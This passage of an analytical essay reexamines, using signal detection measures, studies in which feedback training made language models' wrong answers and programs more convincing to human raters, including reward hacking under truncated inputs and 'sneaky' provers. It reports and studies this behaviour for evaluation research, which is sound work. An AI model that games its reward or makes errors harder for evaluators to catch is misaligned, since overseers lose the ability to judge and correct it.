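That negative gap is odd, because it means raters approved wrong answers more often than right ones and would have made fewer mistakes by tossing a coin. Counting "unsure" as a rejection doesn't explain it, because a rater who was always unsure would be wrong about half the time, not 58.5% of the time. The assumed base rate doesn't explain it either, since with F at 65.1% and E at 58.5%, H is lower than F for any base rate above 22%.

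Chance may have contributed, though, since the 4.8-point drop in correct approvals is only about 12 verdicts in 250. Even if H had stayed at its starting level, the rise in F would have lowered d′ to about −0.25. It is safer to conclude that text raters in this arm had no useful sensitivity left than that the trained model's wrong answers were truly more convincing than its right ones.

### How far the estimates could be off

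The base rates are approximate, but the programming and task-specific estimates hardly depend on them. With both reported values of F, raising or lowering the base rate by five points changes d′ by less than 0.04 in either arm. In the general arm, however, the same change puts d′ after training anywhere from about zero to 0.27, which is still below the starting value.

Sampling error matters more. If each d′ rests on about 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs, with one independent verdict on each, its standard error is about 0.18, and the standard error of a difference between two such values is about 0.25. The 0.36 drop in the general arm could therefore be due to chance. The drop of about 0.6 in the programming arm is harder to explain by chance, and the 0.8 drop in the task-specific arm is harder still.

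These margins are rough because the verdicts were not independent and the calculation assumes a simpler design. Each rater judged many outputs, which usually makes estimates less certain. Both versions of the model answered the same questions, which can make a comparison between them more certain. Reweighting also gives some verdicts more influence than others. Only 50 of the 250 questions represent all those on which only one version was right, so a few unusual verdicts there could shift the approval and error figures. Wen and colleagues' own test compared each rater's error rates on the two versions and found a statistically significant increase in all three arms.

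### Could leniency alone have produced these results?

One way to check is to hold d′ at its starting value in each arm and lower the threshold until false approvals reach the level implied by the reported changes. This gives the correct approvals and error rate we would expect if raters had only become more lenient. All figures are in percentage points.

| Arm | Correct approvals, leniency alone | Correct approvals, reconstructed | Error rate, leniency alone | Error rate, reported |
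|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | +11 | −5 | 0 | +15.6 |
| General | +6 | 0 | +1 | +7.4 |
| Programming | +6 | 0 | +8 | +14.4 |

In the text arms, leniency alone would have left the error rate almost unchanged. About half of the answers were right, so the extra correct approvals would have offset nearly all the extra incorrect ones. The observed increases of 7.4 and 15.6 points must therefore come almost entirely from lost sensitivity.

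The result from the programming arm is less clear. Most programs were wrong, so a lower approval threshold would have let through many more bad programs than good ones. This would have raised the error rate by 8 points, more than half of the reported increase, with no loss of sensitivity. However, correct approvals did not rise, which counts against leniency as the whole explanation.

### Did raters lower their standards?

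The criterion, c, also fell in every arm, by about 0.2 in the task-specific arm, 0.25 to 0.43 in the general arm and 0.15 to 0.30 in the programming arm. By the usual definition, raters became more lenient as well as less sensitive, although c can fall without any change in the raters because it depends on the midpoint of the two curves.

Suppose that training makes incorrect programs more convincing by 0.58 standard deviations, without changing correct programs or the raters' threshold. Raters then approve as many correct programs as before and many more incorrect ones, and d′ falls by 0.58. The midpoint between correct and incorrect programs rises by 0.29, so c falls by 0.29 even though the raters' threshold hasn't moved. These are almost exactly the changes in the programming arm when calculated forwards from F before training.

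Relative to the approval threshold, the curve for incorrect outputs rose by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations in all three arms. The curve for correct outputs rose by 0.1 to 0.3 in the general arm, fell by about 0.2 in the task-specific arm, and fell by 0 to 0.2 in the programming arm. A leniency shift would make both kinds of output easier to approve. This happened only in the general arm, and even there the curve for incorrect outputs rose far more.

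Raters are also unlikely to have deliberately applied a more lenient standard to the trained model, because they judged outputs from both versions without knowing which was which. They could still have reacted to its style. If fluent writing makes raters less suspicious, it lowers their threshold for approving fluent outputs, and hit rates and false-positive rates can't distinguish this from an equal increase in how convincing correct and incorrect answers seem. Such a reaction might account for some of the change in the general arm, but it can't explain why approval rose so much more for incorrect outputs than for correct ones.

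Raters' comments fit the idea that the wrong answers themselves had changed. The starting text model's answers sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistakes, while the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The starting model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, whereas the trained model's could pass all three to five of a rater's tests and still fail much of the full set of APPS tests.

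Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness instead of one that imitated human approval, and had raters judge the answers to 160 of the 250 questions. The models answered correctly more often, and the false-positive rate rose much less than in the main experiment. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than additional training itself, made wrong answers more convincing.

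## How far does the main experiment generalise?

The d′ estimates above measure how well raters could tell correct outputs from incorrect ones for a few particular models. They apply to feedback training in general only if those models were trained in an ordinary way. Wen and colleagues call their method "a standard RLHF pipeline" and contrast it with earlier work that made models misleading on purpose. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who wrote the re-examination in ICLR Blogposts, had meant to build on the experiment. When they ran the released code, they found that the models had been missing much of the text they needed.

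### What the models could not see

In the text arms, the model in training saw only the opening of each story, because the code cut stories to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues showed GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. These judgments could be wrong, but GPT-4o could evidently follow the stories, since it answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions correctly from the full versions.

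Given these figures, a model that correctly answers every question it has the information for, and guesses between two options on the rest, will be right about 57% of the time. It could do better only if the options themselves revealed the answer. So although correctness hardly improved in the text arms, it had very little room to improve.

The reward models had even less information. They scored the question, the two options and the model's argument without the story, and the task-specific reward model was also trained on examples without stories. Neither could distinguish an invented quotation from a real one, though both could still score an argument higher because it sounded right.

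The released starting model also answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which Wen and colleagues didn't know. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the feedback training with the original code, each resulting model gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Such a model picks its answer almost regardless of the story and then argues for it. It produces arguments for right and wrong answers in the same way, so they give raters few clues about which answers are right. This may be why d′ ended up near or below zero in the text arms. Before training, an argument that switched sides could reveal a mistake. A reward model without access to the story could penalise such arguments, but it couldn't keep right answers more convincing than wrong ones.

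The programming arm had milder faults. The experiment's code cut off 30% to 35% of problem descriptions at 384 tokens and limited programs to the same length. The limit on programs may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues did find that the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, which left raters to rely on their own tests. But the reward in this arm came from running two tests on each program, and running them doesn't require the description. Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect on programming.

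### The rerun

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general arm with three changes:

- The model in training and the reward model both saw the whole story.
- Llama-3.1-8B replaced Llama-2-7B, which can take in only 4,096 tokens and so could not hold an average passage.
- New prompts asked the model to reason before answering and told the reward model to score arguments by their correctness. They also warned that a fact checker would mark inaccurate quotations, which would count against the model.

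Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell slightly. The appendix instead gives a rise from 36% to 70%, with no explanation for the different starting point, but the gain is large either way. The reward model's scores rose too, so the model was no longer gaining reward at the expense of correctness.

They also ran an ablation, a test that removes one change and keeps the others, to find out how much the missing text mattered. It used the new base model and prompts but cut the stories short again and left them out of the reward model's input. In the table, "reward hacking" means that the reward rises while correctness falls.

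| Run | Base model and prompts | Story | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the original | Old | Cut short for the model, hidden from the reward model | Reward hacking; accuracy fell slightly |
| Ablation | New | Cut short for the model, hidden from the reward model | No reward hacking; accuracy near chance |
| Full rerun | New | Complete for both | No reward hacking; accuracy rose to 72% |

The ablation and the full rerun differ only in the story, so the complete story explains most of the gain in accuracy. It doesn't explain why reward hacking stopped, because that had already happened in the ablation. Either the new base model or the new prompts must have stopped it, but both changed together, so it is unclear which. The ablation also doesn't show whether it matters more that the model sees the story or that the reward model does.

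Chandna and colleagues write in their summary that the reward hacking was entirely due to the missing text, but their ablation contradicts this. They argue more convincingly later that the effect is fragile if a different base model or a more realistic prompt is enough to make it vanish. They also doubt that Llama 2 would have hacked the reward so much if it could have read the full stories, but its short context window rules out a direct test. Each run took about three days on eight GPUs, and they did not retrain the models in the other two arms with complete inputs.

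Their definition of reward hacking also leaves out the case where a model's accuracy stays at chance while its arguments become more persuasive. Correctness hasn't fallen in that case, but raters may still lose sensitivity. Even in the full rerun, the 28% of answers that remained wrong could have become more convincing. Better accuracy could hide that change, and only a new human study of these outputs could rule it out.

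### Was the missing text a bug?

The version of the critique posted on LessWrong on December 1, 2025 includes a reply from the original team, who say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They describe the study as a model organism, a system that researchers build with a known weakness to study its effects. They did not prompt the model to deceive, train it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They see intention as a matter of degree, and they don't accept that a reward with loopholes makes the resulting deception intentional.

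They also argue that the setup is realistic, because truncation is common in popular training software and many companies can't afford to train on long texts, although the leading AI companies probably can. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

The comparison with hurried people doesn't fit the experiment well. Raters in the human study could consult the story, while the reward model saw none of it. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, according to Wen and colleagues. Those people did have to judge without the full story, which is a better precedent for withholding it from the reward model. But Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, including debates between opposing sides and a tool that verified quotations.

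Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper never mentions these choices, even though they could account for its results. A table in the paper's appendix does list the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, options, answer and argument, with no story. But the table also omits the story from the other model's inputs, although the code gave that model the beginning of the story. Readers could not tell from the table what each model saw, or that the code cut the stories short.

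The models that Wen and colleagues trained with a reward for true correctness did become more accurate, which suggests that the optimisation worked. But this result could not have revealed the problem with the reward models, because the reward in that training came directly from the gold labels.

### Which claims survive?

The human measurements still stand, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study and the faults they found were in how the models were trained, not in how raters judged the outputs. Raters approved more of the trained models' wrong answers, and the evidence that they lost sensitivity is as strong as before.

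The critique weakens the claim that ordinary feedback training produces such outputs. In both text arms, the model was trained on a reward that could not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones, a problem most developers would fix before training. The drops in d′ of about 0.4 in the general arm and 0.8 in the task-specific arm therefore describe these outputs, not the usual effect of RLHF. They may still be relevant where a reward model can't check an answer, such as when it scores summaries without access to the source documents.

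The drop of about 0.6 in the programming arm is better evidence of a general effect, because the faults there were milder. But that arm's reward came from automatic tests, and nobody has shown that a reward model trained on raters' verdicts would have the same effect.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on users' own reactions, which they distinguish from the annotators' verdicts used in standard RLHF. They conclude that this experiment probably exaggerates the effect significantly.

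Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of task, did not compare raters of different ability, and asked only whether an output was correct. They expect similar results for open-ended questions and everyday software engineering, because rewards in those areas are subject to the same human weaknesses, but they did not test this.

### Has anyone repeated the human study?

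The obvious next step is to train a model with complete inputs and have raters judge its outputs before and after training. Searches of preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured human raters' ability to tell correct from incorrect outputs in this way. The searches did not cover journals, so a journal may have published one.

*RLHS* (2025) reports the closest recent experiment with people. It compares ordinary RLHF with training on feedback that takes later consequences into account. In each marketplace scenario, ten people used the ordinary RLHF model and ten used the alternative. They rated their satisfaction, learned the outcome, and rated their satisfaction again. Satisfaction with the ordinary RLHF model fell significantly once people knew the outcome, which suggests that they had approved of advice they would have rejected with more information. But the experiment compares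 two trained models, not one model before and after training. It also measures satisfaction instead of verdicts on correctness, so it can't provide a hit rate or a false-positive rate.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares models before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, a reported increase of 48%, and misleading language became more common. In a test of political neutrality, vague "weasel words" increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. But the ratings are pooled across all responses, so we can't tell from them whether evaluators became worse at distinguishing accurate responses from misleading ones.

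An earlier study did track human raters' accuracy during training, but the reward did not come from human feedback. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to predict whether solutions to grade-school maths problems were correct. They then trained a larger model to write solutions that the small model would rate as correct. In its "helpful" role the larger model was meant to write correct solutions, and in its "sneaky" role incorrect ones. As training went on, time-limited raters became more accurate on helpful solutions and less accurate on sneaky ones.

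If the helpful solutions were mostly correct and the sneaky ones mostly incorrect, the hit rate and the false-positive rate both rose. A shift toward leniency would produce this pattern, as would training that made all solutions more convincing. Whether d′ also changed would depend on how much each rate rose. Kirchner and colleagues also found that training for correct answers alone made solutions harder for raters to evaluate, so a model can become harder to judge even when it isn't rewarded for persuasion. A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), leaves human evaluation to future work.

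The best recent evidence on whether the missing text was necessary comes from an experiment with a model as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging its answers. The judge saw each problem and the whole visible solution. Even so, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less well. A model can therefore learn to exploit a judge that has all the relevant text, at least when the judge is weaker than the model.

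This result also makes the length of training important. Chandna and colleagues trained for 536 steps, and accuracy might have fallen if they had continued. But Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four outcomes into one number and can fall either because a judge becomes more lenient or because it loses sensitivity. Their experiment also had no human raters, who may not be misled by the same things as a model judge.

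## Are the raters worse, or are the outputs harder to judge?

Wen and colleagues describe their main result in two ways. They write in the abstract that feedback training makes the model harder to evaluate, which describes a change in the outputs. In a later heading, they write that it weakens people's ability to evaluate, which describes a change in the raters. Both descriptions are based on the same raters' verdicts.

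A value of d′ can't show whether the raters are worse or the outputs are harder to judge. It measures the distance between the distributions of raters' impressions of correct and incorrect outputs, and each impression depends on both the output and the rater. Mathematicians and first-year students, for example, would have different d′ values for the same set of proofs.

### Four ways for d′ to fall

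d′ can fall because raters get tired or lose skill. A tired rater's impressions are more erratic, which widens both curves. d′ measures the distance between the curves in standard deviations, so the same distance gives a smaller d′. If tiredness doubles the variance of the impressions, a d′ of 1.09 drops to 0.77. When a rater forgets how to check a proof, sound and flawed proofs start to look alike, and the curves move closer together.

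Changes in the outputs can also lower d′, even if the raters haven't changed. Wrong answers may look better, or correct answers may look worse, for instance if working code becomes harder to read. Easy errors may also disappear, leaving only hard ones, which lowers d′ even though no kind of output has become more or less convincing.

Suppose a model makes two kinds of error. Raters approve 10% of its blatant errors, 60% of its subtle errors and 70% of its correct answers, and these rates never change. The table shows 1,000 outputs from this model and from two possible successors. The repaired model makes far fewer blatant errors. The disguised model makes as many errors as the original, but most of them are subtle.

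| | Starting model | Repaired model | Disguised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant errors | 400 | 50 | 167 |
| Subtle errors | 100 | 100 | 333 |
| Wrong answers approved | 100 | 65 | 217 |
| F | 20% | 43% | 43% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| c | +0.16 | −0.18 | −0.18 |

With either successor, measured sensitivity halves and the criterion becomes more lenient, although raters would judge any given answer as they did before. The repaired model reduces the number of wrong answers that raters approve from 100 to 65, while the disguised model more than doubles it. F, d′ and c are the same for both successors, so a reader also needs to know how many errors each model makes.

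The main experiment looks more like the disguised model. Correctness hardly changed, and the false-positive rate covered only questions that both versions got wrong, so the rise in F can't come from errors that training removed. The errors on those questions did change, however. Raters of programs often began by looking for code that would crash on an unusual input, such as a line that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer mistakes of this kind. Its errors could still be larger. In one pair of wrong programs that Wen and colleagues compare, the trained model's program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program.

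Approval rates differ widely between types of task. The best-known evidence is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns models released between 2020 and 2023. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and text transformations. They scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how often people expected an average person to fail. They then asked participants, mostly non-experts, to label each output "correct", "incorrect", "evasive" or "unsure".

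Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both simple to check, were the only questions on which participants rarely accepted wrong answers. On other questions, Zhou and colleagues considered human supervision safe at almost no level of difficulty. The models made more errors on harder questions, but participants didn't reject more answers as difficulty increased, even though they could recognise which questions were hard.

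The same study also includes a real case in which easy errors became rarer. The earliest models often produced text that didn't answer the question. Models fine-tuned on instructions or human feedback did this much less, and gave plausible wrong answers instead. If an experiment counts non-answers as incorrect outputs, its F will probably rise after such training, because raters can reject a non-answer much more easily than a plausible mistake.

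### What blind presentation rules out

If the same raters judge both models' outputs in mixed order, without knowing which model wrote what, a lower d′ for the trained model must come from a difference in the outputs, not a loss of rater skill. Any tiredness or carelessness would affect ratings of both models equally.

The raters in Wen and colleagues' study did not know the source of each output, so the results are better described as outputs becoming harder to evaluate than as raters becoming worse. Error rates were higher on the trained model's outputs for 71% of raters in the task-specific arm, 76% in the general arm and 90% in the programming arm. Nothing in these results suggests that the raters would have been less accurate than before if they had gone back to the starting model's outputs.

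Even with blinding, the two models' outputs need to be mixed together. If raters judged most of the starting model's outputs in the first week and most of the trained model's in the second, tiredness could lower d′ for the trained model. The paper's main text describes the blinding but not the order in which raters saw the outputs.

Mixing outputs from the starting and trained models, without telling raters which model wrote each one, also makes the criterion easier to interpret, because raters can't knowingly apply a different threshold to each model. If the calculated criterion still shifts toward leniency, the more likely explanation is that the trained model's outputs, both correct and incorrect, were more convincing by that amount.

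The exception is a rater who is more lenient toward a certain style, and so in effect applies a separate threshold to the model that writes that way. Asking raters to guess which model produced each output would show whether they can tell the models apart. If their guesses are no better than chance, separate thresholds are unlikely, but better guesses wouldn't show that they judge the two models differently.

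### Can c tell a convincing output from a lenient rater?

Psychologists have the same difficulty with optical illusions. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) object to the common habit of treating any change in d′ as a change in perception and any change in c as a change in how people decide. Their counterexample is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outward than when they point inward.

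Suppose someone has to tell 7 cm lines from 5 cm lines, and says "long" whenever a line looks longer than 6 cm. If perceived length varies with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, the hit rate is 80% and the false-positive rate is 20%. Adding outward tails that make every line look 0.8 cm longer raises these rates to 93% and 43%. Sensitivity stays at 1.67, while the criterion c falls from 0 to −0.67. A second person, whose perception varies as much but isn't shifted by the tails, would produce the same figures by saying "long" whenever a line looks longer than 5.2 cm.

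Witt and colleagues simulated ten observers who each judged 1,000 lines, and the illusion changed c but not d′. Moving the observers' threshold instead of the perceived lengths gave similar results. The paper has a 2016 erratum, with code on the laboratory's *Demos and Code* page, but the argument doesn't depend on the simulation because it follows from the formula for c.

Witt and colleagues list several published experiments that made this mistake. In one, two objects moved toward each other on a screen, and people were more likely to report that the objects bounced if a sound played as they met. The sound changed c but not d′, so the researchers concluded that it affected decisions, and they saw no evidence that it affected perception. But c would also change, and d′ would not, if the sound made every pair of objects look more like they were bouncing. Stanislaw and Todorov's guide calls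 a negative c a bias toward responding "yes", and Witt and colleagues warn that this description is easy to misread as a statement about strategy.

The argument applies when both curves move together. Witt and colleagues say that if only one moves, the perceptual change appears in d′ and c reflects only decisions. That isn't correct for c as defined here, because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which moves whenever either curve does. Their claim does hold for −z(F), the distance of the threshold from the centre of the lower curve, as long as that curve stays still. It may well do so in a hearing test, where the lower curve represents silence. Here it represents incorrect outputs, and training can move it by making them more convincing too.

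Witt and colleagues accept that a well-designed experiment can distinguish between explanations that c cannot. They suggest designs that leave less room for decision biases, along with indirect measures that don't rely on what people say. Blind, mixed presentation is one such design. Another is to ask half of the raters whether the output is correct and the other half whether it contains an error. A habit of saying "yes" would raise approvals under the first question and lower them under the second. Low standards and convincing outputs would each raise approvals under both questions, so this test can rule out only the habit.

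The distinction may matter less to a developer than to a psychologist. If every output has become more convincing by the same amount, a stricter threshold restores the old hit and false-positive rates, just as it would if the raters had become lenient.

### Ease of checking as a property of outputs

If outputs can become harder to judge, that difficulty should be measurable. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called error verifiability, the degree to which a model's written justification helps a reader tell whether its answer is correct.

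Their measure uses two verdicts on each answer, one from a judge who sees only the question and answer, and one from a judge who also sees the justification. They sort the answers into four groups according to whether the answer is correct and whether the first verdict was right. They then calculate how often the second verdict is right in each group, and the balanced score is the unweighted average of the four rates. The score is 1 if the second verdict is always right and 0.5 if the second judge guesses at random. A judge who approves everything also scores 0.5, no matter how accurate the model is.

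The balanced score accounts well for base rates, but it doesn't separate sensitivity from leniency. Like accuracy on a balanced test, it can change when raters change their threshold for approval, even if d′ stays the same.

#### The human study

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 university students, who had passed a screening test, on answers to 40 questions from MATH500, a set of competition-style maths problems. Each student judged eight answers with the justification and eight without. They had about three minutes per answer and no scratch paper or calculator. Their accuracy was 83.6% without the justification and 80.9% with it. Each condition had only about 150 verdicts, so the 2.7-point gap could easily be chance. The paper doesn't report the students' hit rates or false-positive rates, so we can't calculate their d′.

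Model judges that had to answer without reasoning first correctly judged 55.0% of the same 40 answers without the justification and 84.8% with it. The justification didn't help the students, probably because they could already work out much of the maths themselves. Verifiability therefore depends on the judge as well as the output, even though the aim was to measure the output.

#### Does training make answers harder to check?

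The comparisons between models use only models as judges. Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, through successive stages of training. In both cases, the finished model had a higher balanced score than the base model on all four benchmarks, by 0.05 to 0.13. These detailed results fit poorly with their conclusion that this training leaves verifiability flat or makes it worse.

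The fall that Zhu and colleagues emphasise came between two intermediate training stages, on a set of grade-school maths problems called GSM8K. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to imitate good answers. The second, direct preference optimization, trains it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, much as in RLHF but without a separate reward model. They suggest that this second stage made wrong answers more convincing.

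We can estimate H and F from their four group results by averaging the two groups of correct answers and the two groups of incorrect ones. The estimates for Tulu on GSM8K are as follows.

| Training stage | H | F | Balanced score | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 1.29 | +0.19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 2.18 | −0.27 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 2.06 | −0.47 |
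| Finished model | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 2.17 | −0.43 |

Between the second and third rows, F rises by eight points, as Zhu and colleagues say, but H rises too. Most of the change is in c, and d′ barely changes. By the same calculation, both H and F rise between these two stages for both models on all four benchmarks. The estimated d′ falls by about 0.1 on GSM8K for each model and rises on the other three benchmarks.

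The judges were the same three models with the same prompts at every stage, so they couldn't have tired, lost skill or relaxed their standards. The justifications must have become more convincing, for right answers as well as wrong ones, although the usual reading would be that the judges became more lenient. Witt and colleagues describe this situation. The estimates are rough because the make-up of the four groups also changed between stages, and human raters might have reacted differently from the models.

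Zhu and colleagues also compared seven finished models and report that the more accurate ones tend to have lower scores. On GSM8K, Qwen3 was right 97.8% of the time and scored 0.65, while Llama 3.1 8B was right 77.9% of the time and scored 0.80. The changing mix could explain this too. A model that errs on only 2% of grade-school problems probably errs on the trickiest ones, and half of its score depends on those few errors. One exception to the trend is Llama 4 Maverick, which was right 90.3% of the time on MATH500 and had the highest score of the seven.

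The strongest evidence that ease of checking can depend on the output comes from experiments that kept the answers and judges the same and rewrote only the justifications to make checking easier. Changing the style, for instance by splitting the text into numbered steps, didn't help consistently. On maths problems, the score rose by 0.02 to 0.08 when the rewriting model first compared the answer with alternative solutions and pointed out where they disagreed. On factual questions, it rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when a stronger model checked each claim and the rewritten justification flagged the doubtful ones.

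### Designs that separate the causes

Raters may change over months of work. The simplest way to check is to have them judge an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with gold labels, before and after the training period. Any real change in the results must then come from the raters. If d′ stays steady on the anchors but falls on the model's current outputs, those outputs have become harder to judge.

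An anchor set also resolves the ambiguity in c. The anchor outputs stay the same, so they can't become more convincing. If c falls on them, the raters have become more lenient, or at least easier to convince.

The anchors should be mixed unmarked into ordinary work so that raters can't recognise them. To keep memory from helping, half of the raters can judge one half of the set first and the other half later, while the rest do the reverse. The set also has to be large, because with 100 verdicts on correct anchors and 100 on incorrect ones at each time, d′ would have to drop by about 0.5 to stand out clearly from chance.

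A second check is to recruit new raters, who can show how people without months of exposure respond to the trained model's outputs. The original raters can't show this because they have already had that exposure by the time the trained model exists. In a full comparison, both groups judge outputs from both models, as in this invented example of d′ values.

| | Starting model's outputs | Trained model's outputs |
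|---|---|---|
| New raters | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Experienced raters | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A simple before-and-after study would compare new raters on the starting model with experienced raters on the trained one, and would show a fall of 0.7. The crossed design attributes 0.5 of that fall to the outputs and 0.2 to the raters. If the experienced raters scored 0.2 on the trained model instead of 0.5, they would be further behind the new raters on its outputs than on the starting model's. Long exposure could have made them trust this model's style in particular. The comparison is fair only if the two groups were equally skilled at the start, so the developer should recruit them together and randomly assign who starts work immediately and who waits.

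Every rater should judge outputs from every model, but a rater who sees two answers to the same question has an unfair advantage when judging the second. To avoid this, one group can judge the starting model's answers to odd-numbered questions and the trained model's answers to even-numbered ones, while another group does the opposite. The student experiment by Zhu and colleagues used a similar scheme. Answers with and without justifications alternated, no student saw the same question twice, and the target was at least three verdicts on each question in each condition. A statistical model with separate terms for raters and items can then estimate both effects together.

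None of these designs shows whether the outputs became harder to judge because individual errors became more convincing or because the mix of errors changed. To find out, researchers have to match errors by difficulty and compare F within each level. In the earlier example, F would stay at 10% for blatant errors and 60% for subtle ones across all three models, which would show that only the mix had changed. People outside the experiment should assign the difficulty levels without knowing which model made each error. If researchers instead define a subtle error as one that the raters missed, F within each level can't change, whatever training has done.

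Matching can also hide the harm that the study is meant to detect. The disguised model in the example would look harmless after matching, even though raters approve more than twice as many of its wrong answers. A study should report both the unmatched F, which gives the full effect of the new outputs on raters, and the matched F, which helps to explain that effect.

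## Can one hit rate and one false-positive rate settle the matter?

Every d′ so far comes from one hit rate and one false-positive rate. Those two numbers are enough only if raters' impressions of incorrect outputs vary as much as their impressions of correct ones, so that the two bell curves have the same width. If the widths differ, the calculated d′ changes with the threshold, and a rater who has only become more lenient can appear to have lost or gained sensitivity.

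### Why the widths may differ

Some wrong programs crash as soon as they run, while others fail only when given an empty list. Raters' impressions of wrong programs may therefore vary more than their impressions of correct ones, which all work. Suppose half of the wrong outputs contain blatant errors and half contain subtle ones, and the average impressions of the two halves are one unit below and one unit above the average for all wrong outputs. If impressions within each half have a standard deviation of 1, impressions of all the wrong outputs together have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or about 1.41.

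Correct outputs vary too. A short proof by a familiar method looks right at once, while a long one by an obscure method may still look doubtful after a full reading. In memory tests, the curve for the items that deserve a "yes" is usually wider. Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, put the standard deviation for studied items about 25% above that for new items. A common explanation is that people pay more attention to some items than to others when studying. But judging a proof is not much like recognising a word, so researchers have to measure the widths for model outputs directly.

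### When only the threshold moves

Suppose a rater's impressions of incorrect outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their impressions of correct outputs have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The rater first approves every output with an impression above 0.5, then lowers the cutoff to −0.5. The outputs and the rater's ability to tell correct from incorrect ones stay the same.

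The first threshold is 1 unit below the centre of the correct outputs, which have a standard deviation of 1.5, so z(H) = 1/1.5 = 0.67. It is 0.5 units above the centre of the incorrect outputs, so z(F) = −0.5 and d′ = 1.17. At the second threshold, z(H) = 2/1.5 = 1.33 and z(F) = 0.5, so d′ = 0.83. The table also shows the results with the two standard deviations swapped.

| Wider curve | Threshold | H | F | d′ |
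|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| Correct outputs | −0.5 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Incorrect outputs | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Incorrect outputs | −0.5 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.67 |

If correct outputs vary more, the calculated d′ drops by 0.33 and wrongly suggests a loss of sensitivity. If incorrect outputs vary more, d′ rises by the same amount, which could hide a real loss. A rater who became more lenient and less sensitive might then have the same d′ before and after.

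More data would make the false result look more convincing. With about 300 independent verdicts on correct outputs and 300 on incorrect ones at each threshold, the drop from 1.17 to 0.83 would be statistically significant about half the time. With 1,000 of each, it would be significant about 95% of the time.

### How often single-point measures mislead

In *Type I error rates and power analyses for single-point sensitivity measures* (2008), Rotello, Masson and Verde simulated experiments with two conditions that had the same sensitivity but different thresholds. They tested five measures that need only one hit rate and one false-positive rate, including d′ and plain accuracy, and counted how often a standard statistical test reported a difference in sensitivity. With a sound measure, the test should report this false difference in about 5% of experiments. The actual rate was often far higher,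 and was lowest when a measure's assumptions matched the data.

Levi and colleagues repeated the exercise with 1,476 combinations of settings and 10,000 simulated experiments for each. When the curves had equal widths, d′ produced false findings about 5% of the time. When the widths differed, the rate rose with the number of participants and trials, reaching at least 98% with 100 participants and 256 trials per condition. Repeating the same experiment with more participants or trials would therefore be even more likely to produce the same false finding.

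Both teams used the same simulated impressions in the two conditions, so only the threshold differed. In a real experiment, chance variation would hide some of the false differences, especially in small samples.

Some evidence also supports d′. Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, points to a very large number of perception and memory experiments in which sensitivity stayed the same when experimenters gave people reasons to shift their thresholds. But if the widths of the two distributions differ by only 25%, moving the threshold by half a standard deviation changes d′ by about 0.1, and many experiments would be too small to detect that change.

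### Building the curve from confidence ratings

Confidence ratings solve the problem because each level of confidence has its own hit rate and false-positive rate. Suppose raters judge 200 correct and 200 incorrect outputs, using a five-level scale to rate how likely each one is to be correct. The counts below are invented. In each row, H and F are the hit rate and false-positive rate if that rating and every higher one counted as approval.

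| Rating | Correct outputs | Incorrect outputs | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 32 | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.00 | −0.99 | 0.99 |
| 75% | 55 | 30 | 0.775 | 0.310 | 0.76 | −0.50 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 32 | 38 | 0.935 | 0.500 | 1.51 | 0.00 | 1.51 |
| 25% | 11 | 38 | 0.990 | 0.690 | 2.33 | 0.50 | 1.83 |
| 0% | 2 | 62 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – | – | – |

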